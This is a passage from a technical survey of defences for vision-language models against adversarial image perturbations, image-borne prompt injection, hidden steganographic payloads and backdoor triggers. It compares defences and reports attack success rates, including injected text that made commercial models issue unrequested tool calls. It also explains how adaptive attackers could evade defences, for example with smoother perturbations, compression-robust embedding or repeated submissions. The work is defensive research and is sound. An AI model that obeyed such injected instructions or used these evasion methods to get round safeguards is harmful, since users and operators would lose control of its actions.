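Researchers have tested most of these defences on different models, images and attacks, so the scores in the previous sections can rarely be compared directly. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) compares fourteen defences on LLaVA-1.5. Its own method, which smooths an image and moves it by a few pixels, did best by a wide margin. But the attacks did not account for defences that work at run time, while the specially trained models probably faced attacks computed directly against them. Few studies test a defence against attackers who know about it, and most of those tests are weak.

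### Fourteen defences on one model

Chen and colleagues attacked 500 images from each of four datasets: two of captions, one of general questions and one of questions about text in images. They ran the attack up to five times per image and counted the lowest score. Each run took 100 steps and used a different reference answer. The table shows average scores for the undefended model and nine of the defences, with text questions listed separately.

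| Defence | Method | Average, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Text questions, clean / 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 80.7 | 25.4 | 16.2 | 48.6% / 10.9% |
| R-LLaVA-G | LLaVA with the robust AdvXL-G encoder | 65.9 | 54.4 | 45.1 | 25.3% / 14.9% |
| AdPO | encoder trained on preferred answers | 75.1 | 46.0 | 32.7 | 35.5% / 17.6% |
| DBD | correction based on altered copies | 80.2 | 28.5 | 18.6 | 47.1% / 11.6% |
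| TTC | counter-noise | 78.4 | 44.9 | 29.1 | 47.3% / 15.2% |
| F3 | counter-noise based on attention | 66.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 31.6% / 21.2% |
| TVM | reduces differences between neighbouring pixels | 79.8 | 63.7 | 55.8 | 46.3% / 33.6% |
| Freq | frequency compression | 76.0 | 66.0 | 60.7 | 35.7% / 29.0% |
| AOM | average over noisy copies | 78.8 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 46.9% / 34.1% |
| SmoothShift | smoothing and a small movement | 79.0 | 73.5 | 70.1 | 45.8% / 42.4% |

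The average combines CIDEr for captions, which can exceed 100, with accuracy for questions, so captions count for more. At 4/255, Freq's average is almost five points higher than TVM's, but accuracy over the two question sets is slightly higher with TVM (47.7% against 46.9%). SmoothShift leads on all four datasets, so its first place does not depend on the weighting. It also led on two newer models. On text questions at 4/255, Qwen3.5-4B scored 56.2% with SmoothShift and 50.3% with the next best defence, while InternVL3.5-4B scored 67.2% and 52.9% respectively.

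DBD, the defence of Liu and colleagues, adds only 2.4 points here, although in their own tests it let CLIP classify more than 90% of attacked images correctly. The gain is probably small here because DBD, like CLIPure, corrects only the single vector that CLIP uses for classification.

The comparison omits diffusion purification, the method DiffCAP uses. In tests by Fu and colleagues, DiffCAP restored all of LLaVA's clean caption score at 4/255 and 78% of its clean accuracy on text questions. SmoothShift restored 89% of the caption score and 87% of the accuracy on text questions. Because the attacks differed, these percentages are only rough evidence that SmoothShift may suit documents better and DiffCAP may suit ordinary photographs better.

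### Why moving an image by three pixels helps

SmoothShift grew out of an experiment with cyclic shifts, which move every pixel in one direction without changing its value. Pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. For one attacked image, a shift of three pixels restored LLaVA's correct answer, but a shift of fourteen, the width of one patch in LLaVA's encoder, did not. Across a set of text questions, most shifts greatly weakened the attack, but shifts of exactly one or two patch widths helped much less. Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B followed the same pattern at their own patch widths.

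The linear model from earlier sections offers an explanation. In the encoder's first step, the attacker's changes to the 588 values of a patch match the signs of the learned weights w, so they add up to ε‖w‖₁. After a shift of fourteen pixels, each patch holds the pixels that its neighbour held before, so the encoder computes the same first vectors and places them elsewhere in the grid.

After a shift of three pixels, most of the pixel changes are multiplied by weights they were not chosen for. If neighbouring weights are unrelated, the changes partly cancel, like random noise, and typically add up to ε‖w‖₂. For 588 randomly chosen weights, this is about one nineteenth of the original effect. The real reduction is probably smaller, because learned weights often vary smoothly across a patch. Added noise, by contrast, leaves the perturbation in place and has to be strong enough to overwhelm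 it.

SmoothShift processes each image in three steps:

1. Choose one of three filters at random and use it to average pixels with similar neighbours.
2. Shift, rotate or scale the result by a random amount.
3. Run the VLM once on the new image.

The movement provides most of the protection. On COCO, one of the caption datasets, LLaVA scored 65.3 at 4/255 with the filters alone, 94.0 with the movement alone and 101.9 with both. The combination also held up better than AOM against much larger perturbations, scoring 83.5 at 16/255 and 61.9 at 32/255, while AOM scored 12.3 and 2.2.

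Donohue found almost the opposite for the BadVision backdoor. Noise weakened it, while rotation and scaling had little effect. Neither study matched the disturbances for strength, but the results suggest that one kind of disturbance may not protect against both perturbations and triggers.

### An unequal test

The attacks on R-LLaVA-G and AdPO were probably stronger than those on the other defences. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) attacked R-LLaVA-G directly and measured COCO scores of 89.7 at 2/255 and 76.6 at 4/255. Chen and colleagues report nearly the same scores, 90.0 and 76.5, which suggests that they also attacked it directly. Perturbations computed on ordinary LLaVA would have done far less damage. As the previous section described, perturbations computed on CLIP with a budget of 8/255 lowered the caption score of a model with the FARE encoder by only about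 3%. AdPO's scores are identical to those its developers had published, which also appear to come from direct attacks.

Reusing published scores exaggerates AdPO's loss on clean images, because ordinary LLaVA answered 37.1% of text questions correctly in the AdPO developers' tests, compared with 48.6% here. In those tests, AdPO lowered the clean average by about one point, from 76.2 to 75.1.

The run-time defences were also tested against a weaker attack. At 4/255, Chen and colleagues' attack cut undefended LLaVA's accuracy on general questions to 30.3%. The two-stage attack of Malik, Shamshad and colleagues cut it to 0.5%.

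These differences in attack could change the ranking. If AdPO kept 97% of its clean average under attacks computed on ordinary LLaVA, as FARE did for captions, it would score about 73 at 4/255, ahead of SmoothShift. This estimate extrapolates from one encoder and one dataset.

Researchers usually test run-time defences with attacks computed on the undefended model. Malik and colleagues tested their drift gate this way and argue that the test is realistic, because an attacker can download a public model without knowing what a company has added to it. Their argument holds only while the defence is secret or rare. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) describes tests with four kinds of attack, including AutoAttack and a 100-step search, all computed on undefended CLIP. Even the long search therefore cannot show how the defence fares against an attacker who accounts for it.

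### Attacks that include the defence

A defence can obstruct the gradients an attacker relies on and still leave the model no more robust. Rounding, for example, gives no useful gradient, and a random step gives a different gradient each time. Researchers use two standard tools to test whether a defence works only because it obstructs gradients.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker optimise an image against a defence that includes steps without a useful gradient. The attacker runs the image through the real defence g but computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of g. A purifier returns almost the same image it receives, so the simplest approximation is to assume that g leaves the image unchanged.

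Expectation over Transformation (EOT) handles randomness. The attacker averages the loss over K random settings of the defence and looks for the perturbation δ that

maximises (1/K) · [ Loss( F(g₁(x + δ)), y ) + … + Loss( F(g_K(x + δ)), y ) ]

The resulting perturbation has to work for many settings instead of one.

Chen and colleagues combined both tools against SmoothShift on text questions. Most of SmoothShift's operations have exact gradients, so they needed BPDA only for a filter that selects neighbours by a threshold. The attack partly circumvented the defence, and averaging over more settings generally lowered accuracy further. Accuracy stayed above the undefended model's 14.9% at 2/255 and 10.9% at 4/255, but these are low baselines compared with the 43.8% and 42.4% that SmoothShift reached under oblivious attacks. The downward trend suggests that a more thorough attack would succeed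 more often.

SmoothShift depends on the attacker not knowing the exact shift. Perturbations computed for one shift worked best at that shift and usually lost strength at others. A fixed shift would give little protection, because an attacker could compute the perturbation for it. With patches of 14 × 14 pixels, there are 196 possible alignments, including the original one. Random settings also help less if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If an attack succeeds for 10% of the settings, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65%.

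The choice of approximation also affects the results. To compare SmoothShift with other defences, Chen and colleagues calculated the attack's gradients as though each entire defence left the image unchanged. When a defence shifts the image, this assigns each gradient to a pixel several places away from the correct one, which weakens the attack. The comparison therefore probably makes SmoothShift look stronger than it is.

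Other adaptive tests have similar weaknesses. *PDA* (2026) describes a defence that varies the text given to the model and combines the answers. Three EOT attacks lowered its accuracy on general questions from 75% to between 70% and 74%, and on a set of object pictures from 57% to between 53% and 55%. But the same attacks also lowered the undefended model's accuracy on general questions, from 45% to between 40% and 42%. An attack aimed at the undefended model should harm it at least as much as one aimed at the defence, so the original attack was weaker than it could have been. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that another defence kept its advantage under EOT, but the attack averaged over no more than four settings.

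Liu and colleagues used BPDA and EOT to attack DBD, which estimates a direction in which to move an image's vector. The adaptive attack made that direction point away from the correct class, so the defence could push the image further towards a wrong answer. However, these perturbations were much less effective against CLIP without the defence, so an attacker who does not know whether DBD is running would have to compromise between the two cases.

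### Perturbations that redirect the model

In a prompt injection attack, content in a model's input makes the model carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, computed image perturbations for this attack on one version of MiniGPT-4 and tested them on that model and four others. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in at least 90% of attempts on each model for one set of photographs. The table summarises the attack success rates with five defences, across all five models and three datasets.

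| Defence | Average ASR | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothVLM | 2.9% | 0–9.8% |
| JPEG compression | 15.1% | 5.9–24.5% |
| Random rotation | 23.7% | 9.8–35.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 24.0% | 4.9–38.8% |
| DPS (partial views and a correcting prompt) | 31.2% | 0–71.8% |

SmoothVLM's success is surprising because its developers acknowledge that it is vulnerable to small changes spread over the whole image. One explanation is that blackening random pixels acts as strong noise. Blackening 5% to 20% of the pixels, as its developers did, produces noise with a standard deviation of about 26 to 48 levels for a pixel value of 120. In tests by Malik and colleagues, noise of roughly 30 levels restored much of CLIP's accuracy. The attack also concentrates its changes around the most important part of the image, which makes it more like the adversarial patches SmoothVLM was designed to stop.

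Rotation and resizing were less effective against Yang and colleagues' attack than SmoothShift's movements were against other attacks. Their attack suppresses fine detail in the perturbation to make it harder to see, and a smooth pattern changes little when it moves by a few pixels. If that explains the result, an attacker who knows about SmoothShift could weaken its protection by using smoother perturbations.

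None of these attacks took the defences into account, and a low ASR does not mean that the model answered the user's question correctly.

### Instructions written in the image

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested injection by placing a line of text at the top of a document image. The text told the model to begin its response with a tool call that the user had not requested. It was usually visible, so the results apply more to written instructions than to hidden modifications. The researchers tested 100 documents on each of three commercial models from early 2026, using wording they had developed against models without the defences.

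| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and restoring it | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Instruction to treat image text as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Reading out the text and filtering it | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered text plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered text between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

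Reading out the text means a second model transcribes the image and the VLM receives the transcript along with the picture. Chen, Tsai and colleagues conclude that this approach reduced attacks most consistently, but in their results the warnings appear to have mattered more than the transcript. Filtering the transcript without a warning left an average ASR of 34%, about the same as JPEG compression (37%). Adding a warning halved the ASR to 17%, and an instruction to treat image text as data brought it to 20% without any transcript.

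Transcription can help only if the second model recognises the text. It offers no obvious protection against a perturbation without letters, or against a payload that a program decodes from the file. Faint text is an intermediate case because it affects some models but not others. When the researchers reduced the contrast until the text's background nearly matched the page, the ASR fell to 0% on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but was still 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test the defences on this faint text.

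Computed perturbations were much less dangerous to these commercial models. The researchers optimised perturbations of unlimited size on three open VLMs, but none of them made a commercial model produce the required tool call or disclose the private information. An attacker who cannot calculate gradients on the target may therefore do better with words than with a perturbation, which makes noise-based defences less relevant to such systems.

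### Costs and assumptions

Run-time defences vary widely in how much time and memory they use. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that DiffPure raised the average response time from 3.28 seconds without a defence to 7.22 seconds, and memory use from 15.7 to 18.3 gibibytes. DiffPure stopped every attempt in one group of prompt-injection attacks on three VLMs, but it made the models worse at ordinary tasks, especially those involving images with a lot of text.

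Their own defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), finds the 5% of image vectors that most affect the model's internal state before it produces its first word and replaces them with zeros. It took 3.50 seconds and reduced the average ASR from above 90% to between 0% and 1.6%, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. GTM works less well if the attacker's chosen answer begins with the same word as the model's normal answer. In a separate test of such cases, 24.6% of attacks succeeded. An attacker who knows about GTM could choose such answers deliberately, but Zhang, Ma and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

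The table below lists the drawbacks and tests from this and earlier sections. The performance losses on clean images come from different tests, so they can be compared only roughly.

| Defence | Additional cost | Loss on clean images | Strongest attacker tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothShift | one filter and one movement per image | average from 80.7 to 79.0 | knows the method but not the random setting |
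| AOM | several encoder runs per image | average from 80.7 to 78.8 | ignores the defence |
| F3 | answers take about four times as long | average from 80.7 to 66.6 | ignores the defence |
| DiffPure | answers take about twice as long | text questions from 37.1% to 20.9% | knows the defence (image classifiers only) |
| GTM | answers take about 7% longer | almost none | ignores the defence |
| SmoothVLM | up to ten model runs and a judge | not comparable; up to a third of answers changed on attacked images | ignores the defence (perturbations) |
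| Transcript with warnings | one run of a second model | not measured | ignores the defence |
| AdPO | training only | average from 76.2 to 75.1 | attacks the trained model directly |
| R-LLaVA-G | training only | average from 80.7 to 65.9 | attacks the trained model directly |
| Randomised smoothing | hundreds to thousands of model runs | high, because the noise obscures detail | any attacker, within a small radius |

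## Whether protection carries over to unseen embedding schemes

A detector that recognises one embedding scheme almost perfectly can miss nearly every image made with another. Defences that do not look for a particular scheme transfer better. Resizing and compression, for example, damage most payloads whatever the scheme, although an attacker who knows the processing can train a scheme to survive it. A model that resists all small changes to an image resists any scheme that makes only small changes, but this does not stop a separate program from decoding the payload. No known study has tested a VLM defence on embedding schemes not used to develop it, so the conclusions for VLMs combine results from other settings.

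### Near-perfect detection of known schemes

Steganalysis can support a noise-based defence by picking out the images that need strong noise or purification. *Stego Battlefield*, by Sun and colleagues, introduced SADBench, a benchmark that tests eight detectors on twelve embedding schemes. Seven schemes hide a picture and five hide text. One detector uses hand-designed statistics, and the other seven are neural networks.

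The cover images came from two collections, ALASKA#2, from which the researchers drew 7,200 photographs, and DIV2K, a smaller set of high-quality photographs. The payloads were hateful memes and harmful instructions instead of the random bits that earlier benchmarks mostly used. Half of the test images carried a payload. The main score was

F1 = 2·TP / ( 2·TP + FP + FN )

where TP is the number of stego images the detector catches, FP the number of clean images it wrongly flags and FN the number of stego images it misses. A detector that flags every image scores 0.67, and one that flags none scores 0.

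When the training and test images came from the same scheme and collection, the two best detectors, StegNet and SiaStegNet, scored between 0.97 and 1.00, except on SteganoGAN (0.88 to 0.90) and, on DIV2K, an early picture-hiding scheme called DS (0.92 to 0.94). High visual quality did not help the attacker much. DeepMIH's stego images were the most faithful, with a PSNR of 44.1 dB on ALASKA#2, yet StegNet scored 0.997 on them.

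Training a detector also took at most half an hour, and checking an image typically took about 1.5 milliseconds, whereas training DeepMIH took 153 hours. A defender who has examples of a new scheme can therefore catch up quickly, but getting those examples is the difficult part.

### The same detectors on unseen schemes

Sun and colleagues then trained detectors on one scheme and tested them on others.

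| Detector | Training scheme | F1, same scheme | F1, unseen schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | StegFormer | 0.98 | DS 0.01, CRoSS 0.01, DeepMIH 0.06 |
| SiaStegNet | HiDDeN | 0.98 | CLPSTNet 0.03, FNNS 0.00, RoSteALS 0.00, SteganoGAN 0.00 |
| XuNet | DS | 0.83 | CRoSS 0.08 |
| XuNet | CRoSS | 1.00 | HiNet 0.88, PRIS 0.88, UDH 0.86, DeepMIH 0.74 |

An F1 of 0.01 means the detector catches at most about 1% of the stego images. StegNet's failure on CRoSS shows that it does not simply measure how much an image has changed. CRoSS generates a new picture with a diffusion model, and that picture typically differs from the cover by about 27 pixel levels, compared with about 2 for StegFormer.

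Sun and colleagues attribute such failures to traces specific to each scheme. A detector trained on clean images and StegFormer images only has to find some pattern that separates the two groups. The easiest may be a regular residue that StegFormer's network leaves in the fine detail. Training does not require the detector to detect any other residue, so it classifies images without StegFormer's residue as clean. The last row of the table shows that detection can transfer when two schemes leave similar traces, but a defender cannot tell in advance whether the next scheme will resemble a known one.

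Detectors also failed on some known schemes when the photographs came from another collection. StegNet's score on DS fell from 0.99 to 0.03 between ALASKA#2 and DIV2K, and SiaStegNet's score on CLPSTNet fell from 0.98 to 0.03 in the opposite direction. Most of the neural detectors still recognised PRIS and CRoSS almost perfectly in both directions. Because the researchers trained most schemes separately on each collection, the detectors were probably tested on a retrained copy of the scheme as well as new photographs. If the retraining contributed to the failures, an attacker could evade a detector by retraining the same scheme on different photographs.

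Detectors also transferred poorly between hidden pictures and hidden text. Those trained on one type and tested on the other had average F1 scores of only 0.10 to 0.30. A detector trained on hidden pictures would therefore give little protection against hidden text instructions.

These results may make the detectors look slightly worse than they are. F1 depends on the threshold at which a detector flags an image, and a lower threshold might catch some unseen schemes but raise more false alarms. Sun and colleagues report a threshold-free measure only for matched tests. The scores in the table also match those for DIV2K, which has only 800 training images, so the detectors may have learned narrower patterns than they would from a larger set. But the detectors did just as badly in the tests that switched between pictures and text, which used ALASKA#2.

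The problem predates learned schemes, though it used to be milder. In *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis* (2021), a detector trained on WOW, a hand-designed scheme, had an error rate of 7.6% on WOW, 14.8% on S-UNIWARD, 28.5% on MiPOD and 33.0% on HILL, compared with 50% for guessing. All four schemes tend to make changes in textured areas, where they are hard to notice, which may explain why some of the detector's ability carried over. *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for Image Steganalysis with Shared Normalization* (2017) found that changing the scheme harmed its detector more than changing the payload size.

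### Training a detector on simulated variety

Better training can reduce the problem, at least for hidden pictures. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding*, trained one invertible network both to hide pictures and to recover them. They also trained it to return clean images unchanged from the recovery step. To test an image, the defender runs the recovery step and compares the output with the input. The detector flags the image if the two differ enough that the PSNR between them is below 25 dB.

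The network generates its own stego images during training and varies their strength:

stego′ = stego + λ · ( cover − stego )

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1 for each image. At λ = 0.9, only a tenth of the original change remains. This forces the detector to recognise traces of many strengths, although all of them come from the same network.

The researchers trained the detector on photographs of faces and tested it on other photographs and on schemes from other developers. The table shows accuracy on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, where guessing would give 50%. StegNet was trained on stego images generated by the new network.

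| Detector | Weng | HiNet | LiDiNet | StegFormer | StegMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | 88.6% | 61.7% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 79.9% |
| New detector, fixed strength | 98.1% | 73.4% | 50.3% | 50.5% | 84.3% |
| New detector, varied strength | 90.3% | 90.2% | 86.5% | 81.2% | 90.1% |

Accuracy with varied strength ranged from 76.6% to 100% across the three test collections. HiNet is not a fully unseen scheme, because the detector is based on it, but StegFormer and StegMamba use quite different networks.

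False alarms may limit the detector's practical value. Its accuracy on COCO was between 90.1% and 90.8% in five of the seven tests, which suggests that it caught almost every stego image in those five and that most of its errors were false alarms. If so, it flagged about a fifth of the clean images on COCO and, by the same reasoning, about a quarter on ImageNet. This would make a service unusable if it rejected every flagged image, but might be tolerable if it only purified them. The researchers tested the detector only on hidden pictures, which require far more data than a written instruction and probably leave stronger traces.

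### Damaging a payload without recognising it

Sanitising does not require recognising the embedding scheme. In their paper on SUDS, Robinette, Wang and colleagues contrast the method with steganalysis that relies on signatures of known techniques. Robinette, Moyer and Johnson point out that SUDS was trained only on clean images, so its training included none of the three schemes it was tested on.

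Ordinary image processing can have the same advantage. Sun and colleagues processed stego images from DIV2K in several ways and tried to recover the hidden text. For the "resized" images, they shrank each image to 75% of its width and height and enlarged it again.

| Scheme | Exact recovery, unprocessed | Sharpened | Resized | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLPSTNet | 92% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| FNNS | 89% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
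| SteganoGAN | 74% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| HiDDeN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RoSteALS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two schemes never recovered a complete text even without processing, so only the first three are informative. The study gives the JPEG quality setting as 95 in one place and 75 in another, so the strength of the compression is uncertain. The difference may not matter much, because storing colour at half the resolution in each direction, with the quality set to 100, also reduced exact recovery to zero.

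Exact recovery is a strict measure, and some of the message may remain. After resizing, CLPSTNet's decoder still read 84.8% of the bits correctly. If an attacker encoded the message with an ideal error-correcting code and the errors were independent, each embedded bit could carry

1 + 0.152 · log₂ 0.152 + 0.848 · log₂ 0.848 ≈ 0.39 bits

of it. A 100-character sentence would then need about 2,100 embedded bits instead of 800. This estimate is probably too generous, because some bits of English text are easy to guess. A decoder that always returned the commonest value for each of a letter's eight bits would get only about a quarter of them wrong. The same effect may explain why HiDDeN's bit error rate stayed near 21% or 22% with and without resizing although its messages were unreadable.

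For SteganoGAN and FNNS, the bit error rate before processing equals the share of failed messages, which suggests that their decoders return either the whole text or nothing. Their 100% error rate after resizing therefore does not prove that resizing removed every trace of the message.

Some hidden pictures survived the resizing. The PSNR between the original and recovered payload fell only from 31.1 to 23.6 dB for DS and from 19.1 to 18.6 dB for CRoSS, while the other five schemes ended between 6.1 and 12.8 dB. A hidden picture can contain written instructions, so a program that recovered it could still pass those instructions to a VLM. No test has established whether the letters would be legible at these PSNR values.

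### A proof that covers schemes nobody has invented

Research on watermarks provides a more general argument. An invisible watermark is a short payload that identifies an image's origin, so a method for removing watermarks can also serve as a defence against hidden messages. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, add Gaussian noise to an image or to a compressed description of it and then rebuild the picture, much as DiffPure does. They prove that a detector with a false-alarm rate of a must miss at least

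Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − L·Δ/σ )

of the watermarked images. Here Δ is the length of the change that the watermark makes, σ the strength of the noise and L the factor by which the compressed description stretches or shrinks the change. If the defender adds noise directly to the pixels, L is 1. With σ equal to Δ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, every possible detector misses at least 91% of the watermarks. The proof uses only the size of the change, so it applies to future schemes too. A payload that nobody can detect is also one that nobody can read.

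This requires noise as extreme as certified radii do. A payload in every lowest bit of a 224 × 224 image has a length of 1.08, so the defender would need noise of about 275 pixel levels. The requirement is high because the proof allows for a detector that is given both the original image and the exact watermarked version. A real decoder is not given the message in advance, so much weaker noise usually stops it. For example, noise of one level is enough for a simple LSB payload, but the proof does not cover noise that weak.

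Rebuilding the image removed over 99% of the marks from three of the four watermarking schemes tested. The fourth, StegaStamp, changes the image more (PSNR of 28.5 dB), and only a diffusion model with a lot of noise removed its marks effectively. These watermarks held 32 or 96 bits, enough for 4 or 12 characters. A written instruction is longer, which leaves less room to repeat each bit, so the instruction should be easier to destroy at the same visual quality.

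The proof does not help against a message that changes the visible content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that Tree-Ring, a watermark that influences the composition of a generated picture, resisted their method. An instruction to a VLM could likewise survive purification if it were carried by objects or layout, which purification is supposed to preserve.

*Disentangle and Drop* (2026) learns to split an image into a part that describes the visible content and a residual that tends to contain the watermark, then rebuilds the image with the residual suppressed. During training, the method disturbs coarse, medium and fine detail so that it does not depend on a payload occupying one frequency range. It requires no knowledge of the key, message or embedding scheme. But it targets watermarks, so its effect on longer messages is uncertain.

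### Schemes trained to survive the defence

Processing that defeats today's embedding schemes may fail against a scheme designed to survive it. Sun and colleagues tested images produced by DeepMIH on three social media platforms, using ten images per platform. The payloads survived on X and Instagram, which did not compress the images further, but Facebook's compression made them unrecoverable.

The researchers then estimated Facebook's compression settings and retrained DeepMIH with that compression simulated between the hiding and recovery steps. Retraining raised the PSNR of the payload recovered after Facebook's compression from 9.8 dB to 20.9 dB, which reduced the typical error from about 83 pixel levels to 23. Structural similarity, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.11 to 0.68. DeepMIH normally reaches about 47 dB on unprocessed images, so the retrained scheme recovered a recognisable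 picture but not an accurate copy. The study did not repeat the test with hidden text, where a few errors can make a message useless.

Embedding schemes can also be trained to survive noise. In *Denoising and enhancement for robust image steganography*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a picture-hiding scheme against Gaussian noise and JPEG compression and gave its decoder two networks that remove noise. With noise of 10 pixel levels, ten times what a simple LSB payload can withstand, the scheme recovered hidden pictures at 30.2 dB, a typical error of about 8 levels. With JPEG at quality 80, it reached 27.7 dB on a different image collection. In *Odysseus*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) similarly report that a learned embedding withstood added noise and largely evaded detectors trained on older schemes.

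A defence without signatures doesn't require knowledge of the embedding scheme, but it works much better if the scheme's designer did not know how the defence would process the image.

### Why random processing is harder to train against

Sun and colleagues recommend that platforms vary their compression settings at random. They did not test this, but the way JPEG works suggests it should help.

JPEG rounds each frequency coefficient to a multiple of a step size. Suppose a scheme designed for a step of 10 represents a 0 with a coefficient of 20 and a 1 with 30. Compression with that step leaves both values unchanged. With a step of 24, both become 24, and the bit is lost. For the bit to survive either step, the scheme must put the two values further apart, which changes the picture more, or repeat the bit elsewhere, which leaves less room for the message.

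An attacker can still train an embedding scheme on the whole range of settings by averaging over the defence's random choices, as in the attacks on random defences in the previous section. The defender can widen that range only so far before legitimate images become unreadable.

Real compression also obstructs the gradients the attacker needs for this training, as Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) explain in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*. Watermark developers therefore train on smooth approximations of compression, sometimes mixed with real compression, and the result depends on how accurate the approximations are. When Bistroń and Piotrowski kept the hiding network fixed and trained only the decoder on compressed images, the decoder became worse at reading the payload, even at the compression settings used in training. DeepMIH's improvement is consistent with this result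 because its retraining could also change how the scheme embedded the payload.

Shifting or cropping an image makes the decoder read from the wrong place, even if the payload is intact. Bistroń and Piotrowski studied schemes that assign each part of the message to a block of the image. Such schemes can tolerate only shifts that are small relative to the block. With one bit per block, an 800-bit message in a 336 × 336 image leaves blocks about 12 pixels wide. Hiding a longer instruction requires smaller blocks, which makes the message more vulnerable to random shifts. Smaller blocks also put the message into finer detail, which compression and blurring tend to remove.

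For these reasons, a defender is probably better off combining random resizing, movement and compression than relying on a single fixed filter. No one has measured how well the combination would protect against a scheme trained on the same range of transformations.

### Coverage by budget

Adversarial training offers another way to protect against unseen embedding schemes. If a model answers correctly for every change of up to 4/255 per pixel value, it answers correctly for every stego image within that limit, whichever scheme produced it. A model trained on examples of known schemes, by contrast, has learned about only a few of the possible changes within the limit.

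The published quality scores reveal which schemes can fit. If no value changes by more than ε levels, the mean squared error is at most ε², so a budget of 4/255 implies a PSNR of at least

10 · log₁₀( 255² / 4² ) ≈ 36.1 dB

A stricter test uses the average size of the changes. Each squared change is at most ε times the size of that change, so the mean squared error cannot exceed ε times the average change. The table shows both tests applied to the results of Sun and colleagues on ALASKA#2.

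| Scheme | Payload | PSNR (dB) | Average change (levels) | Could all changes be within 4 levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMIH | picture | 44.1 | 1.3 | yes |
| StegFormer | picture | 42.0 | 1.4 | yes |
| CLPSTNet | text | 41.6 | 1.1 | no, by a small margin |
| SteganoGAN | text | 40.2 | 2.0 | yes |
| UDH | picture | 36.1 | 3.3 | no |
| FNNS | text | 35.6 | 3.3 | no |
| HiNet | picture | 34.9 | 3.4 | no |
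| HiDDeN | text | 33.0 | 4.6 | no |
| DS | picture | 32.6 | 4.5 | no |
| PRIS | picture | 30.8 | 5.4 | no |
| RoSteALS | text | 27.7 | 7.3 | no |
| CRoSS | picture | 19.9 | 17.1 | no |

At least nine of the twelve schemes exceed the budget somewhere in the image. The other three may exceed it too, because a low average can include a few large changes. PRIS, RoSteALS and CRoSS exceed even 8/255.

These figures describe the original file, but the budget applies to the image that reaches the vision encoder. If the VLM shrinks the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, the largest change to any pixel usually gets smaller and cannot get larger. A scheme that exceeds the budget in a large photograph may therefore fall within it after resizing.

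Real models are only partly robust to perturbations within the budget they were trained on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA with their dual fine-tuning, which used a budget of 4/255. The table shows averages over two caption datasets and four question datasets.

| Vision encoder | Captions: clean / 2/255 / 4/255 | Questions: clean / 2/255 / 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 / 5.9 / 3.1 | 55.3% / 2.5% / 0.4% |
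| Dual fine-tuning | 80.8 / 41.5 / 32.7 | 47.5% / 30.1% / 24.5% |

At a budget of 4/255, the tuned model lost almost half of its accuracy on questions. But these attacks searched for harmful changes, so an ordinary payload within the budget should do much less damage than the table shows. A scheme trained to mislead the encoder, like Pathade's learned method, could do more damage.

Adversarial training can help somewhat beyond its budget, as the tests by Malik and colleagues showed. The *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting* study trained a defence for CLIP at 1/255 and reports a surprisingly high 68.9% accuracy on pictures of pets under AutoAttack at 4/255. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the FARE encoder, trained at 4/255, reached only 26.4% on the same collection and under the same budget. The first defence was trained on labelled pictures of the pets and FARE was not, which may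 explain part of the gap. A less effective attack in the first study could explain the rest. But a defence's training budget gives no reason to expect protection against a particular scheme that exceeds it.

### What transfers on each route

On the decoding route, where a program extracts hidden text from an image file and passes it to the language model, random processing of the file is the most promising protection against unseen schemes. The evidence comes from tests of payload recovery, not of complete VLM systems, so its effect on an AI agent that opens uploaded files is inferred. A more robust vision encoder does not help here. A company can also discard the original file after processing it, or prevent the agent from running programs on uploaded images. Blocking such programs would work against every scheme, because the language model would never receive the decoded text.

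On the steering route, the best reason to expect protection against new schemes is coverage by budget, meaning that the defence covers any change within a size limit. Experiments on VLMs support this for computed perturbations, and it should extend to stego images because embedding also changes pixel values. Purification should also transfer, because it does not depend on how the attacker made the change. Neither inference has been tested directly on a VLM with a range of unseen schemes. A detector trained on known schemes offers much less assurance, particularly if the system purifies only the images the detector flags.

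Protection is least certain to carry over on the **trigger route**. Adversarial training of the original encoder gives no protection once the attacker has replaced that encoder, and further training of the tampered one may not remove the backdoor. SUDS blocked one trigger without prior exposure to its embedding scheme, and noise weakened another, but both triggers depended on detail that the defence removed, and an attacker can choose a trigger that does not depend on such detail.

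## Benchmarks and how to test a defence

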